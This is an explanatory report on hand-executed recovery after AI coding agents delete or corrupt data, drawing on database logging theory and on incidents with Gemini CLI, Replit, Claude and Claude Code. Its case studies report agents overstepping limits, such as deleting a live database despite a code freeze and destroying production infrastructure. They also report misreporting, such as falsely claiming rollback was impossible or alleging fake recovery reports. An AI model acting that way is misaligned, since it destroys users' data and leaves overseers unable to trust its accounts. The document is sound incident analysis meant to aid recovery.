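# Human-executed recovery after AI agent failures: what logs and backups must contain

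## What a person needs to know to repair an agent's damage

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools that read or change real systems. It can edit files, run shell commands, update a database or send email, often taking many steps without a person approving each one. Agents sometimes delete, corrupt or leak data. If there is no automatic undo, or nobody trusts it, people have to repair the damage by hand, using whatever records survive.

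In his July 2025 essay *Remediation*, Jack Vanlightly asked whether the logs or journal hold enough information for humans to repair an agent's damage themselves, and whether there are backups or old versions they can use. He was responding to two incidents, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database and Google's Gemini CLI lost a user's files. He left the question open but suggested looking to databases and file systems for the foundations of an answer. The designers of these systems have dealt with failed and mistaken changes for decades, and they worked out fairly precisely what a record must contain before anyone can use it to restore data.

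### What an agent leaves behind

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns requests in that text into real operations and returns the results. These requests, known as tool calls, include shell commands, file edits and requests to another program's interface. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) also counts permissions, memory, policy checks and recovery as parts of the harness, since this is the layer where an organisation can still shape what happens before, during and after an action. Because tool calls pass through the harness, it can record them for use in repair, but it does not necessarily capture their effects. For example, a shell command can start a script that rewrites a thousand files, and the harness may record only the command and the script's printed output.

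A trace log is any stored, step-by-step record of what an agent did. One kind is the session transcript, in which the harness stores the messages, tool calls and tool results of one run. A journal is a record that software writes before or with each change, in enough detail for someone to repeat or reverse that change. Reversing an overwrite requires the before-image, which is the value or content as it was just before the change. Vanlightly says a journal can be used to undo changes and for forensic analysis that guides a manual recovery. After an overwrite or a deletion, a trace log without before-images supports only the forensic analysis, unless the agent read the old content earlier in the run and the transcript preserved it.

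A person can also use copies of whole states to repair damage. A snapshot is a copy of a whole volume, database or folder at one moment. A backup is a copy kept for restoration, and it is independent only if the action that destroys the original cannot also destroy the copy. A nightly snapshot is not independent if the same password can delete both it and the database. A checkpoint is a state that the harness saves so that a run or its files can return to it. Some services also offer soft delete, which keeps deleted data hidden for a set period before destroying it.

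Rollback is a repair that automatically restores an earlier saved state. Compensation is a new action, such as a refund or a correction notice, that offsets an effect nobody can reverse.

### When automatic undo is missing or unsafe

Rollback needs an earlier state to return to. If an agent permanently deletes a file from a local disk and no backup exists, running its commands in reverse cannot restore the file, because none of the commands contains it. Vanlightly describes the same kind of loss in the cloud, where a command deletes a production server with live customer data and there is no snapshot.

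There are also external effects, which are consequences outside the systems that the operator controls, such as someone reading a misdirected email. Restoring saved state cannot reverse them. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorts actions by what a recovery system has to do about them. The system does not need to undo work on a temporary file. It can and must undo an ordinary database update if the surrounding work fails. It cannot undo what Gray called a "real" action, such as dispensing cash. Gray's remedy was to delay real actions until the surrounding work had succeeded. That is hard to arrange for an agent, because its next step often depends on the result of the last one.

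Even when an undo function exists, letting the agent use it may be a bad idea. Vanlightly describes "mental model drift", in which the agent's working description of the system no longer matches the system's real state. The Gemini CLI agent, for instance, kept moving files into a folder it had failed to create. An agent in that condition would plan the repair from the same wrong description, and Vanlightly doubted that he would want it even to try. An agent can also wrongly rule out a repair. Replit's agent told its user that rollback was impossible, but he ran it anyway and got his data back.

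Undo tools that involve no AI model can have the same fault. A rollback that works from the agent's own list of changed files will not restore any file missing from that list. If the tool keeps its saved copies in a folder that the agent deletes, the copies are lost too. Vanlightly therefore argued for recovery mechanisms that do not depend on the agent's state, with people carrying out some of the steps.

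### Six questions for the person doing the repair

Whoever takes over has six things to find out.

1. What did the agent do? The answer needs the tool calls in order, with their targets and their results. In a bare list of requests, a command that failed looks the same as one that succeeded.
2. What was there before? A list of deleted file names measures the loss but does not contain the files.
3. What has changed since? Other people and programs carry on working after the error. A legitimate change made after the agent's change is a later write, and a plain restore would erase it.
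4. What left the system? Emails, payments and files that outsiders have opened need compensation, and somebody has to know whom to contact.
5. Which copies survive, and can anyone read them? An encrypted backup is no help to people who have lost the key.
6. Who has the access and the knowledge to restore them? The person who notices the damage may have no right to open the log, and an administrator with every right may not know what a correct price or a complete case file looks like.

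Access to the evidence gets less attention than the other questions, and better logging does not settle it. Shi and DiFranzo point out that different people need different evidence from the same event. Developers need the detailed sequence of steps and the state of the environment. An outsider whose booking an agent has cancelled may need to know only what the agent did to her booking, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. One trace rarely serves everybody, because the full version may expose sensitive data and a summary may omit the detail someone needs to dispute a decision.

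The database recovery literature covers in detail what happened, what preceded it and what followed it, but includes little about who has the access needed to make repairs.

### Write-ahead logging

Databases group changes into transactions. A transaction takes effect as a whole or not at all, and once it commits, its effects survive a crash. To make this possible, the database keeps a log. In Gray's description, each log record contains the transaction's name, links to that transaction's previous and next records, the time, the type of operation, the object, its old value (the before-image) and its new value. The record usually holds only the part of the object that changed, such as one field of a customer's entry, which keeps the log to a manageable size.

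The order in which a system writes its log and data matters as much as what the log contains. *ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes a recovery method that IBM built, to varying degrees, into DB2 and several other systems. The method relies on write-ahead logging. The system must save at least the undo part of a log record, which allows a change to be reversed, to storage that survives a crash before the changed page replaces the old version on disk. It must also save the redo parts of all of a transaction's records there before the transaction finishes committing. If the system wrote the changed page first, a crash could leave the new data on disk with no copy of the old value.

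Every log record receives a log sequence number, and the numbers only rise. Each page of data carries the number of the latest update to it. After a crash, ARIES makes three passes:

- It scans the log from the last checkpoint record to find out which transactions were unfinished and which pages may be out of date. (A checkpoint in this setting is a periodic note of what was in progress, and does not contain a copy of the data.)
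- It repeats every logged update that had not reached the disk, including those of unfinished transactions. A page number lower than the record's number means that the update is missing.
- It rolls back the unfinished transactions, which the paper calls losers, starting with the most recent change.

ARIES also logs each step of the rollback. If a second crash interrupts the recovery, the log shows which changes the system has already reversed, so it does not reverse them again. A person repairing damage by hand also needs to record each completed step. Otherwise, a colleague who takes over halfway may undo part of the repair or apply it twice.

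A log of this kind covers the first three questions. The operation and the new value record what happened, and the old value records what was there before. The sequence numbers show whether the page was written to later. If the page's number is higher than the one in the agent's log record, the page has changed since, and a person can read the log forward from that record to find what changed and which transaction changed it.

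Restart recovery, however, reverses only transactions that had not committed, so it does not undo an agent's committed mistake. If an agent sets a price to zero and commits, the database treats the change as valid, and ARIES would restore the zero after a crash. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) describes such transactions as committed "erroneously". They were valid as far as the system could detect, people discovered the problem later, and standard recovery offers no support for undoing them. The log may well contain the information needed to reverse the change, but a person has to retrieve it.

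The log must also still exist when someone needs it for a repair. Mohan and colleagues allow operators to discard archived log records once they have full copies of the database and no longer need the records to rebuild lost data. That schedule suits disk failures, which people notice quickly, but a wrong price or a missing customer can go unnoticed for longer than the log is kept.

### Recording the command or recording the values

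A log can hold the commands someone gave or the data those commands changed, and much of what a person can restore depends on which it holds. *Binary Logging Formats*, in the MySQL database manual, describes both. Statement-based logging stores the commands, and row-based logging, now the default, stores how each row of a table changed.

A log of commands takes less space than a log of changed rows, and according to MySQL's comparison of the formats, people can also use it to audit the database. But a command does not always determine its result. For example, a command to delete 100 rows from a table without a stated order doesn't specify which rows, so running it again on a copy may delete different ones. Row-based logging avoids this problem by recording the affected rows, but it produces larger logs. By default, it also leaves out the original command, so a reader can see what changed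 but not the command that changed it, unless an optional setting is turned on to include it.

An agent's session transcript resembles a statement log. It records shell commands and their output, but many deletion commands print nothing. If a command selected its targets by a pattern, such as every file with a certain ending, which files were lost depends on what the folder contained when the command ran, and the transcript may not show that.

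A log that records data values may still omit the old ones. MariaDB's *binlog_row_image* documents a setting, in a database closely related to MySQL, that controls which columns of a changed row are logged. With FULL, the default, the log holds every column from before and after the change. With MINIMAL, it holds only the columns that identify the row from before the change and only the changed columns from after it. A person who looks up a deleted customer in a MINIMAL log may therefore find only the customer's number. Percona's *binlog row image*, a page from a database software vendor, warns that MINIMAL skips data essential for recovery from human mistakes. The same gap would hinder recovery from an agent's mistakes.

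A person can reverse one class of change using the command alone. Mohan and colleagues give the example of a log record that reads, in effect, "add 5 to this field". Subtracting 5 reverses the change, so no before-image is needed. Setting a field to 0 can't be reversed this way, because every starting value leads to the same result.

Additions can also be undone in any order, as Gray noted. If a field starts at *x*, the agent adds *a*, and a clerk later adds *b*, the field then holds *x* + *a* + *b*. Subtracting *a* leaves *x* + *b*, which is what the clerk's change alone would have produced. Gray wrote that no one knew how far this trick would generalise. The trick does not help with overwritten files or deleted rows.

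### A worked example: one price, two changes

A shop's database lists a product at 40. At 10:00 an agent sets the price to 0 by mistake. At 10:20 a clerk notices and sets it to 45, the price the shop now wants. At 11:00 the manager hears that an agent has been altering prices, looks at the database and finds 45. In the table, we assume that each log covers both the agent's change and the clerk's.

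| What survives | What the manager can work out | What the manager can restore |
|---|---|---|
| A log of tool names only | A price tool ran at 10:00 and again at 10:20 | Nothing |
| A log of new values | The agent wrote 0, then the clerk wrote 45 | 45, should somebody overwrite it; not 40 |
| A log of old and new values | 40 became 0, then 0 became 45 | Either 40 or 45 |
| A snapshot from 09:00 | The price was 40 at 09:00 | 40, but restoring the whole snapshot erases 45 and every other change since 09:00 |

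If the log records only tool names, the manager cannot tell whether 45 is the agent's mistake or a colleague's correction, and could easily distrust the number even though it is correct.

The log of new values is enough to show that the price should be left alone. But it doesn't contain the earlier price of 40 unless it goes back to when somebody first entered it. If the clerk hadn't stepped in, the price would still be 0, and the recent entries wouldn't show what to replace it with.

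The log of old and new values is the most complete of the four, but it also makes a careless repair easy. Undoing the agent's entry by restoring the old value, 40, would overwrite the clerk's 45. Gray wrote that if a transaction updates an item and then aborts after a second transaction has updated the same item, the second update should stay. A simple check enforces this rule by restoring the old value only if the current value still equals the one the agent wrote. Here the current value is 45 and the agent wrote 0, so the repair stops and a person reviews the entry. The check works even if the log records only the agent's changes, as an agent's own trace log often does.

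This check can fail, though. Suppose the clerk had decided at 10:20 to give the product away and had entered 0 on purpose. The current value would match the agent's, and the repair would overwrite the clerk's decision. Checking a number that rises with every write, like the sequence number in ARIES, avoids this problem because the number changes even when the value does not.

The command is worth logging along with the values, because the values alone may not be enough to determine the correct price. Suppose the clerk had used a function that raises prices by 5 instead of typing a new price. The database would now hold 5, and the log of values would show 40 to 0, then 0 to 5. The correct price is 45, which appears nowhere in the log. To work it out, the manager has to know that the clerk meant to add 5, not set the price to 5, and only the command records that.

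The snapshot is easiest to use if the manager restores it to a separate database alongside the live one, reads the old price of 40 and copies it across by hand if anyone needs it. Comparing the snapshot with the live data would not reveal the error, because a change from 40 to 45 looks like an ordinary price rise. The snapshot can also be out of date. If somebody had changed the price at 09:30, the 09:00 copy would give the wrong old value.

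A log can bring the snapshot up to date. The manual of PostgreSQL, an open-source database, describes starting from a base backup, replaying the archived write-ahead log, and stopping at any chosen moment after the backup. With a suitable 09:00 backup and an unbroken log, the manager can rebuild the database as it stood just before 10:00 and read the price there. The log doesn't need to contain old values, because an earlier copy and a full record of new values can together replace a before-image. This method takes more time than reading a before-image and requires a second place to run the database.

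### Repairing what no restore can reach

Suppose an agent sets a product's price to zero for twenty minutes, and three customers order it and receive confirmations. Restoring the correct price does not change those orders, and the price log does not contain the customers' names. The manager needs the order records, and then has to decide whether to honour the sales, cancel them or bill the customers.

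Gray traced the idea of compensation to bookkeeping. Accountants who find an error leave the original entry in place, annotate it, and make a new compensating entry. Similarly, if someone was underpaid, another transaction pays the difference. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) applied compensation to long transactions. A saga is a long transaction that can be written as a sequence of shorter ones, with other people's transactions running in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions run to amend the part that did. An agent's run is often similar, with many separate steps that each take effect immediately while other people go on working, but some of those steps may have no compensating action.

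Compensation requires more information from the records than restoring does. Korth and colleagues use the example of a customer who returns goods. The store needs the details of the sale, such as the price, the method of payment and the date. The sale may also have led the store to order new stock from the supplier or add the customer to its mailing list. Whether to reverse those actions depends on the store's policy, and no log contains the decision. Korth and colleagues require only that the resulting state be consistent, not that it match the state that would have existed without the sale.

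According to Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, compensation differs between applications and works only if the application has kept enough information to undo the effects of each step. The compensating steps should also be safe to repeat, in case compensation fails partway.

Gray proposed collecting this information as each action happens. His example was a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel with separate companies for a customer who may later cancel. Each completed booking would return the name and details of the transaction that cancels it, called a compensating transaction, and the system would keep these in a log that users can read. If no program could do the cancelling, the compensating transaction might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". Gray admitted that this might not seem very satisfying, but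 he preferred it to fully manual recovery because the person would at least receive a list of what had happened and what remained to undo.

Published work on AI agents has paid more attention to recording actions than to repairing them. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public sources, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly engineering, documentation, security and governance material. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 and recovery in 2, even though the selection favoured sources with plenty of technical detail. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next, and similarly found that the research concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it. Both reviews cover published work, and operators may have recovery tools that they have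 never documented publicly. Incidents from the past year and a half show more directly what was available when somebody needed to repair the damage.

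## Gemini CLI, Replit and a law professor's notes: when the agent's own account helps and when it misleads

In July 2025 two people lost data to coding agents within days of each other. In November 2026 a law professor came back from lunch to a note from another agent about files it had deleted. Each agent wrote an explanation that was among the first evidence its user had. Parts of these explanations were accurate enough to work from, but other parts would have prevented a one-click recovery.

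### Gemini CLI: moving files into a folder that did not exist

Slashdot relayed the account of Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, who was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's open-source command-line coding agent. He asked it to move the files from his coding experiments with Anthropic's Claude into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project", but when he looked for the folder on his desktop, it wasn't there. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, he reported that the move commands had overwritten all but one file. The public evidence comes from Gupta himself, who posted a write-up, a GitHub issue and a transcript of the session.

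Gupta had also wanted to rename the folder he was working in. According to a WinBuzzer article in the AI Incident Database, the agent could not do that from inside the folder, so it proposed creating a new one and moving everything there. Vanlightly, who read the transcript, writes that the command to create the folder failed and the agent carried on as though it had worked. It moved the files one at a time, listed the original folder, found no files there and reported that this stage was complete.

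The loss follows from how operating systems handle a move. If the destination is an existing folder, the file goes inside it and keeps its name. If nothing exists at that path, Windows and Unix-like systems normally rename the file to the last part of the path. The first move therefore produces a file with the folder's name, and that file is already at the destination when the second move runs.

What happens next depends on the command. On Unix-like systems, `mv` normally replaces the existing file without asking. The `move` command in the Windows command prompt asks first when a person types it, but not when it runs inside a batch script or with the option that turns the question off. PowerShell's own move command stops with an error unless the user forces it. On Gupta's account, the replacements went ahead. With three files and a missing folder called `new`, the sequence would look like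 this:

| Command | What the agent's next step assumed | What the disk held at the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Create folder `new` | An empty folder | Nothing |
| Move `a.txt` to `new` | A folder containing `a.txt` | A file called `new`, with the contents of `a.txt` |
| Move `b.txt` to `new` | A folder containing both files | A file called `new`, with the contents of `b.txt` |
| Move `c.txt` to `new` | A folder containing all three | A file called `new`, with the contents of `c.txt` |

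Listing the destination after the first command would have revealed the problem, but listing the original folder could not, because a successful move also empties that folder.

Only the last file survives, but it has lost its name and extension, so a search for `c.txt` finds nothing and double-clicking may not open it. Someone with the full command list could work out where it is and what it was called. They could also find the names of the other files, but not their contents, because a move command contains only two paths. Gupta's files came from earlier work with Claude, so transcripts of those sessions, if he still had them, might have been a better source for the lost code than the command list.

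The overwritten contents may also remain on the disk for a while. Replacing a file usually marks its old space as free without erasing it, and recovery software can sometimes read that space until something else fills it. In *CRITICAL BUG*, an unverified July 2026 post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Google's Antigravity agent had wiped his drive. The agent warned him that further use of the computer could overwrite the deleted files, and suggested checking OneDrive from another device before trying recovery software. This was sound general advice, but the agent also stated as fact that the files were still on the disk, which it had no obvious way of knowing. Many solid-state drives clear freed space soon after a deletion.

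Gemini's final message to Gupta also makes two claims that need to be checked separately. It said the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently", according to commenters who quoted it in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage. The folder did not exist, so the command had failed, but that doesn't show whether it failed silently. Commands normally return an exit code, which is zero on success, and often an error message when they fail. Only the harness's record of these would show whether the failure produced no warning or the agent missed one.

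According to the same message, the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location", but a move command names its destination, so the location was in the agent's own commands. One reader in the forum thread *Another AI fail. Letting AI write code and modify your file system* objected that this explanation "doesn't make sense". The agent also wrote that security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder, and then called the failure irreversible. The restriction is the most useful part for a person doing the repair. The agent had searched one empty folder, but not the place where the surviving file was. Its conclusion that the failure was irreversible was nearly right for the other files, but it had not done the search needed to support it.

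### Replit: a rollback that the agent said was impossible

Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit's agent and had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no more changes. By SaaStr's count, he had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent deleted the live database anyway. According to LatestLY, the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission and that the lost data covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

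The command is a better lead than the confession around it, but it doesn't fully describe what happened. `npm run` starts a script defined in the project's files, and `db:push` is only the script's name. To know what the script did to the database, a person reading the log would need the script's definition as of that day and its output.

When Lemkin asked why it had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and on request it scored the disaster at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware. Neither answer helps with recovery. SaaStr's account includes a more useful detail, that the agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. Either the queries were looking in the wrong place or data was already missing. These call for different repairs, because if data was already missing, the state just before the commands is not a good one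 to restore. A database log could show which of the two happened.

The agent's statement about recovery was wrong. In a post of 19 July, quoted in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that Replit had assured him that its rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. He added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data "manually", which is consistent with his post if Fortune meant that he started the rollback himself. His post is the more direct source. SaaStr later wrote that the false information "nearly prevented data recovery".

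Lemkin could have checked the claim without the agent. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that returned the app to an earlier checkpoint and also reverted database changes. Dhaka Stream reported that Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, also said publicly that the company had backups and a one-click restore for the whole project. According to Fortune, Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the options, but the difference doesn't affect the repair.

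The documentation described the rollback as affecting the development environment, yet Lemkin used it to recover live data. According to SaaStr, its team had not realised that the preview and development versions of the app shared a database. If the live app also used that database, this would explain both how the agent could reach customer data and why the rollback could restore it. Nobody at Replit appears to have confirmed this, but the possibility is a good reason to check which database a restore function covers before relying on it.

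According to the passage The Stack quoted, the rollback also discarded all changes made after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits and the "AI conversation context". Anyone using a function like this should first export the conversation and copy the current data, even if the data looks ruined. Otherwise the rollback may erase later writes and the best available description of what went wrong.

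Replit's quick response, according to Fortune, included automatic separation of development and production databases, improvements to the rollback system, and a planning-only mode in which users can work with the agent without risking live code. Separating the databases addresses the cause most directly, because an agent confined to a development database cannot delete customer records. But rolling back the development database may then no longer restore customer records, so the production database needs its own restore method and someone who knows how to use it.

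### Claude's note to William Baude

William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message, which he later posted as a screenshot. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* quotes the message. Claude wrote that it had deleted his final syllabus for autumn 2026 and "all top-level Class N 2023 notes by accident, and they are not restored". It had also found one wrong citation, to page 485 instead of 484, but had not edited the notes.

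According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Claude asked in the note whether it should "retry from the browser pane" or whether Baude could restore the files from Dropbox, an online storage service that keeps a synchronised copy of a user's folders. Baude recovered everything through Dropbox's version history. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记* that Baude told his story on X on 6 November and that Claude disclosed the deletion before he had noticed it.

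A person can act on a message like this because it named the loss, didn't claim a repair that hadn't happened, and pointed to a place where copies might exist. Early disclosure matters because services like Dropbox keep deleted files only for a limited time. If Baude had discovered that the 2023 notes were missing only when he next taught from them, the copies might have expired.

The message still didn't list every deleted file. "Class N" stands for an unstated number of files, and "top-level" is clear only to someone who knows which folder Claude was working in. Published versions of the message also differ on the syllabus's file type, which is .docx in NDTV and .doc in Tom's Hardware. Dropbox's list of deleted files settles such questions because it comes from the service that handled the deletions and gives direct access to the files' contents.

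Claude also wrote that it had not edited the notes. This needed checking by comparing the current files with their earlier versions, because if Claude was wrong, restoring only the deleted files would have left altered ones in place. The word "retry" also leaves it unclear whether Claude had already attempted a restore, though IT之家 took the message to mean that it had not. Someone taking over a repair would want to see the tool calls, because a failed attempt can also move or overwrite files.

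The note contained no explanation for the deletion. According to Prothom Alo (2026), a Bangladeshi newspaper, Baude had not told Claude to reorganise anything, and neither the cause nor the version of Claude is known. He recovered all the files without that information, but it would be more useful to someone trying to prevent another deletion.

### Testimony and records

An agent's explanation is text the model generates from the instructions, earlier messages and tool results in its context. A record is what the harness or storage system writes as an operation takes place. A session transcript contains both, often a line apart, and they are easy to confuse. For example, the model may write "I have created the folder" when the exit code from the operating system shows that the command failed.

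Programmers in the Hacker News discussion of Gupta's post disagreed about whether it is useful to ask an agent why it did something. One argued that a model can't inspect its own reasoning and only imitates a person answering the question. Another accepted this but replied that the model can at least reread its context. Some products don't show users the full context, and where they do, it may be too long to read in a hurry, so the agent's summary can be a quick way to learn what it contains. A third suggested testing the model by writing a false history, presenting it to the model as its own and asking for its reasons. In his experience, the model gives reasons for actions it never took.

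These are users' observations, not measurements, but they suggest that an agent's account is most useful when the questions are about which commands ran, on which paths and with what output. A person can compare those answers with the transcript, so the agent is helping them search the record and an error wastes a few minutes. Nobody can check the agent's answers about its motives.

An apologetic tone is a poor guide to whether an agent's account is accurate. Gemini called its failure complete and catastrophic but was wrong about where the files had gone. Claude blamed its own carelessness in its reply to Baude, and its earlier note had been right about the loss. The PocketOS agent, which deleted a company's database in April 2026, also wrote a confession.

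Harness records also have faults. The programmer who defended asking the agent had also seen tools that didn't tell the model whether a terminal command had succeeded, and others that cut off so much of the output that it was useless. If the harness stores only the shortened output, anyone who reads it later will be missing the same information. Harness records can show what the agent requested, but someone has to check the disk, database or storage service itself to find out what exists now.

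### Before believing "it is gone"

The person handling the recovery should first stop the agent and anything else writing to the affected disk or database, then find out where the agent looked. Gemini could search only one folder, so the files it failed to find could still have been elsewhere on the computer. Someone with wider access should check every destination named in the commands, including the parent folder and any file that has the name of a missing folder. Most deletion commands bypass the recycle bin, so an empty bin doesn't show whether the files were deleted.

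The person doing the recovery can next check for copies that the agent may not have known about or been able to open. Lemkin's case shows that the provider's documentation and support staff are more reliable sources on rollback than the provider's agent. It is safest to check version histories and deleted-file lists from another device, through an account the agent cannot use. Baude's deleted files were still in Dropbox's history, but an agent signed in to the same account through a browser might be able to purge that history too.

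If a restore function exists, the responder should restore the data into a separate copy where the product allows it. Otherwise, the responder should save the current state and the transcript, and find out how far back the restore goes, before running it.

### Before believing "it is restored"

A false claim of success can do more harm than a false report of loss, because people stop looking for the data while the backups expire. An unverified complaint on Google's forum, *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, alleges that the tool has produced fake recovery reports saying everything was fixed. Someone replied that screenshots and logs would make it easier to tell what had happened. Responders need the same evidence to check any report of a successful repair.

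Agents sometimes repair their own deletions. In the Hacker News thread, a programmer described asking Claude for a small clean-up and watching it delete an entire source file, notice the mistake and run an undo command in his version-control system. He thought it was the wrong command, but it worked because he had told the agent to save a version after every terminal command, so it had a recent one to restore. Nobody could have told from the agent's statement that it would restore the file whether such a version existed.

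The check should start from a list that the agent did not write, such as an old folder listing, a backup catalogue or the storage service's record of deletions. Matching names are not enough, because an agent can create a new file under an old name and fill it with plausible text. If an earlier copy exists, comparing hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents) shows whether the two files are identical. If none exists, somebody who knows the material has to read the files, and for the law professor's notes that would have been Baude.

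For a database, the number of rows is a quick first check. Lemkin could have compared the restored tables with the figure of 1,206 executives, but that number came from the agent, so an older report or export would be a stronger check. Row counts can match even when values are wrong, so the responder should also compare a sample of records with invoices, emails or other material from outside the database. The responder should then confirm that the live application is reading from the restored database, and look for legitimate entries made between the restore point and the deletion.

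## DataTalks.Club: infrastructure rebuilt from its description, data saved by a hidden snapshot

Lemkin and Baude recovered their data by running restore functions themselves, but Alexey Grigorev had none left to run. On the night of 26 February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted the servers, network and database behind the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community he founded that runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and its nightly backups had disappeared too. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* gives a timeline of the deletion and the roughly 24-hour recovery.

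### How a clean-up reached the production database

Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a tool made by HashiCorp. The user writes text files, called the configuration, describing the infrastructure they want, such as a private network, two servers and a database of a certain size. `terraform plan` lists the changes needed to match the configuration, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` removes everything Terraform manages.

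Terraform also needs a state file. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, this file links each configuration entry to a real object, for example a server entry called "foo" to the machine with the ID i-abcd1234. By default, Terraform keeps the file in the folder where the user runs it. HashiCorp recommends storing it remotely so that teammates work from the same state. Grigorev worked alone, but he had just changed computers. He assumed his state was stored remotely, but it was still on the old machine.

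Grigorev wanted to move the website of AI Shipping Labs, another project, to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Claude advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he added the new one to the existing setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Without the state file, Terraform treated the production infrastructure as nonexistent and planned to build all of it again. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said the plan contained about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, notes that users can make Claude Code ask before certain actions. Grigorev had turned these requests off, so Claude was already applying the plan while he was still taking in the number. By the time he stopped it, Claude had created some duplicate resources.

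Grigorev told Claude to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder from his old computer, copied the archive to the new one and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the one for production, and Grigorev didn't notice. Claude then suggested `terraform destroy` as "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates through AWS's tool. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* describes using the command to clear away temporary objects, and Grigorev let Claude run it.

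According to HashiCorp, the command terminates every resource listed in the state and leaves alone anything the project does not manage. Its effect therefore depended on when Claude ran it:

| Moment | What the state file listed | What `terraform destroy` would delete |
|---|---|---|
| On the new computer, before the first `apply` | Nothing | Nothing |
| After the interrupted `apply` | The duplicates | The duplicates |
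| After Claude unpacked the archive | The production infrastructure | The production infrastructure |

Someone with only the logged command could not tell which of these had happened. They would also need the state file from that moment or Terraform's output, which normally lists the objects before destroying them. The tool call that unpacked the archive explains the loss, but a search of the transcript for deletion commands would miss it. The old state file predated the duplicates, so it could not have listed them. Grigorev's account implies that the remaining duplicates disappeared as well, but anyone cleaning up after a similar accident should look for leftovers.

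### An event log entry with no snapshot behind it

At about 11 PM Grigorev found the site down and opened the AWS console. The database, network, load balancers and servers were all gone. He asked Claude where the database was, and Claude correctly answered that it had been deleted. He told Rootly that he was calm at first because he knew AWS made a backup every night at 2 AM.

The database ran on Amazon RDS, AWS's managed database service. The RDS console listed no snapshots. The event log showed a backup at 2 AM that day, 21 hours before the deletion, but nothing opened when he clicked the entry. He could not tell whether the snapshot no longer existed or was only hidden from him.

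In AWS's examples, a backup event contains the database's name, a time and a message such as "Finished DB Instance backup". It is good evidence that a backup ran, but it contains none of the database's data and doesn't show what happened to the backup afterwards. According to AWS's *Viewing Amazon RDS events*, the console's Events tab covers the past 24 hours, and customers can retrieve older events for up to 14 days. If Grigorev was using that tab, the 2 AM entry would have dropped off it three hours later. AWS directs customers to CloudTrail, its log of requests to its services, for the parameters of a request. A responder could look there for the deletion request's instructions about the backups.

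Around midnight Grigorev opened a support ticket and wrote to someone he knew at AWS. When no answer came, he upgraded to Business support, which added about 10% to his bill and for which AWS promised to respond to production failures within an hour. AWS's free plan covers only account and billing questions and requests for higher service limits, and Grigorev told Rootly that he could not open a technical ticket without paying.

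Support replied in about 40 minutes. AWS had received a request to delete everything and had deleted the database and all the snapshots, but support could still see a snapshot on AWS's side that did not appear in Grigorev's console. He and support discussed it between 1 and 2 AM on a call that lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The support engineer tried to recover the snapshot, then passed the case to an internal team. At about 10 PM on 27 February, AWS told Grigorev that the snapshot was ready, and it appeared in his console.

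Grigorev knew Terraform well enough to teach it and had full control of his own account, but he could not open the only full copy anyone had found. He had to buy a support contract in the middle of the night to reach the people who could.

### Why the snapshots went with the database

RDS automated backups combine a daily snapshot with transaction logs, which AWS saves every five minutes. According to AWS's *Backup and recovery for Amazon RDS*, customers can use them to restore a database to any second in the retention period, usually up to about five minutes ago. They protect well against a bad change inside a database that still exists, but deleting the database normally deletes them too. AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, the reference page for the deletion request, lists immediate removal of automated backups as the default.

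Other copies last longer, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* and AWS's *Retaining automated backups*:

| Copy | What happens to it when someone deletes the database |
|---|---|
| Automated backups | AWS deletes them unless the request says to keep them; if kept, they expire at the end of their retention period |
| Automated backups replicated to another AWS region | AWS keeps them in the other region |
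| Final snapshot, made during the deletion | It does not expire, but the request can tell AWS not to make one |
| Manual snapshots, made earlier by the customer | They remain until somebody deletes them |

By default, then, automated backups are not independent of the database. Manual snapshots survive the request that deletes it, but an agent with permission to delete snapshots could remove them with a second request. Using AWS Backup, a separate service, doesn't guarantee independence either, because AWS treats its scheduled copies of a database as manual snapshots but its continuous ones as automated backups.

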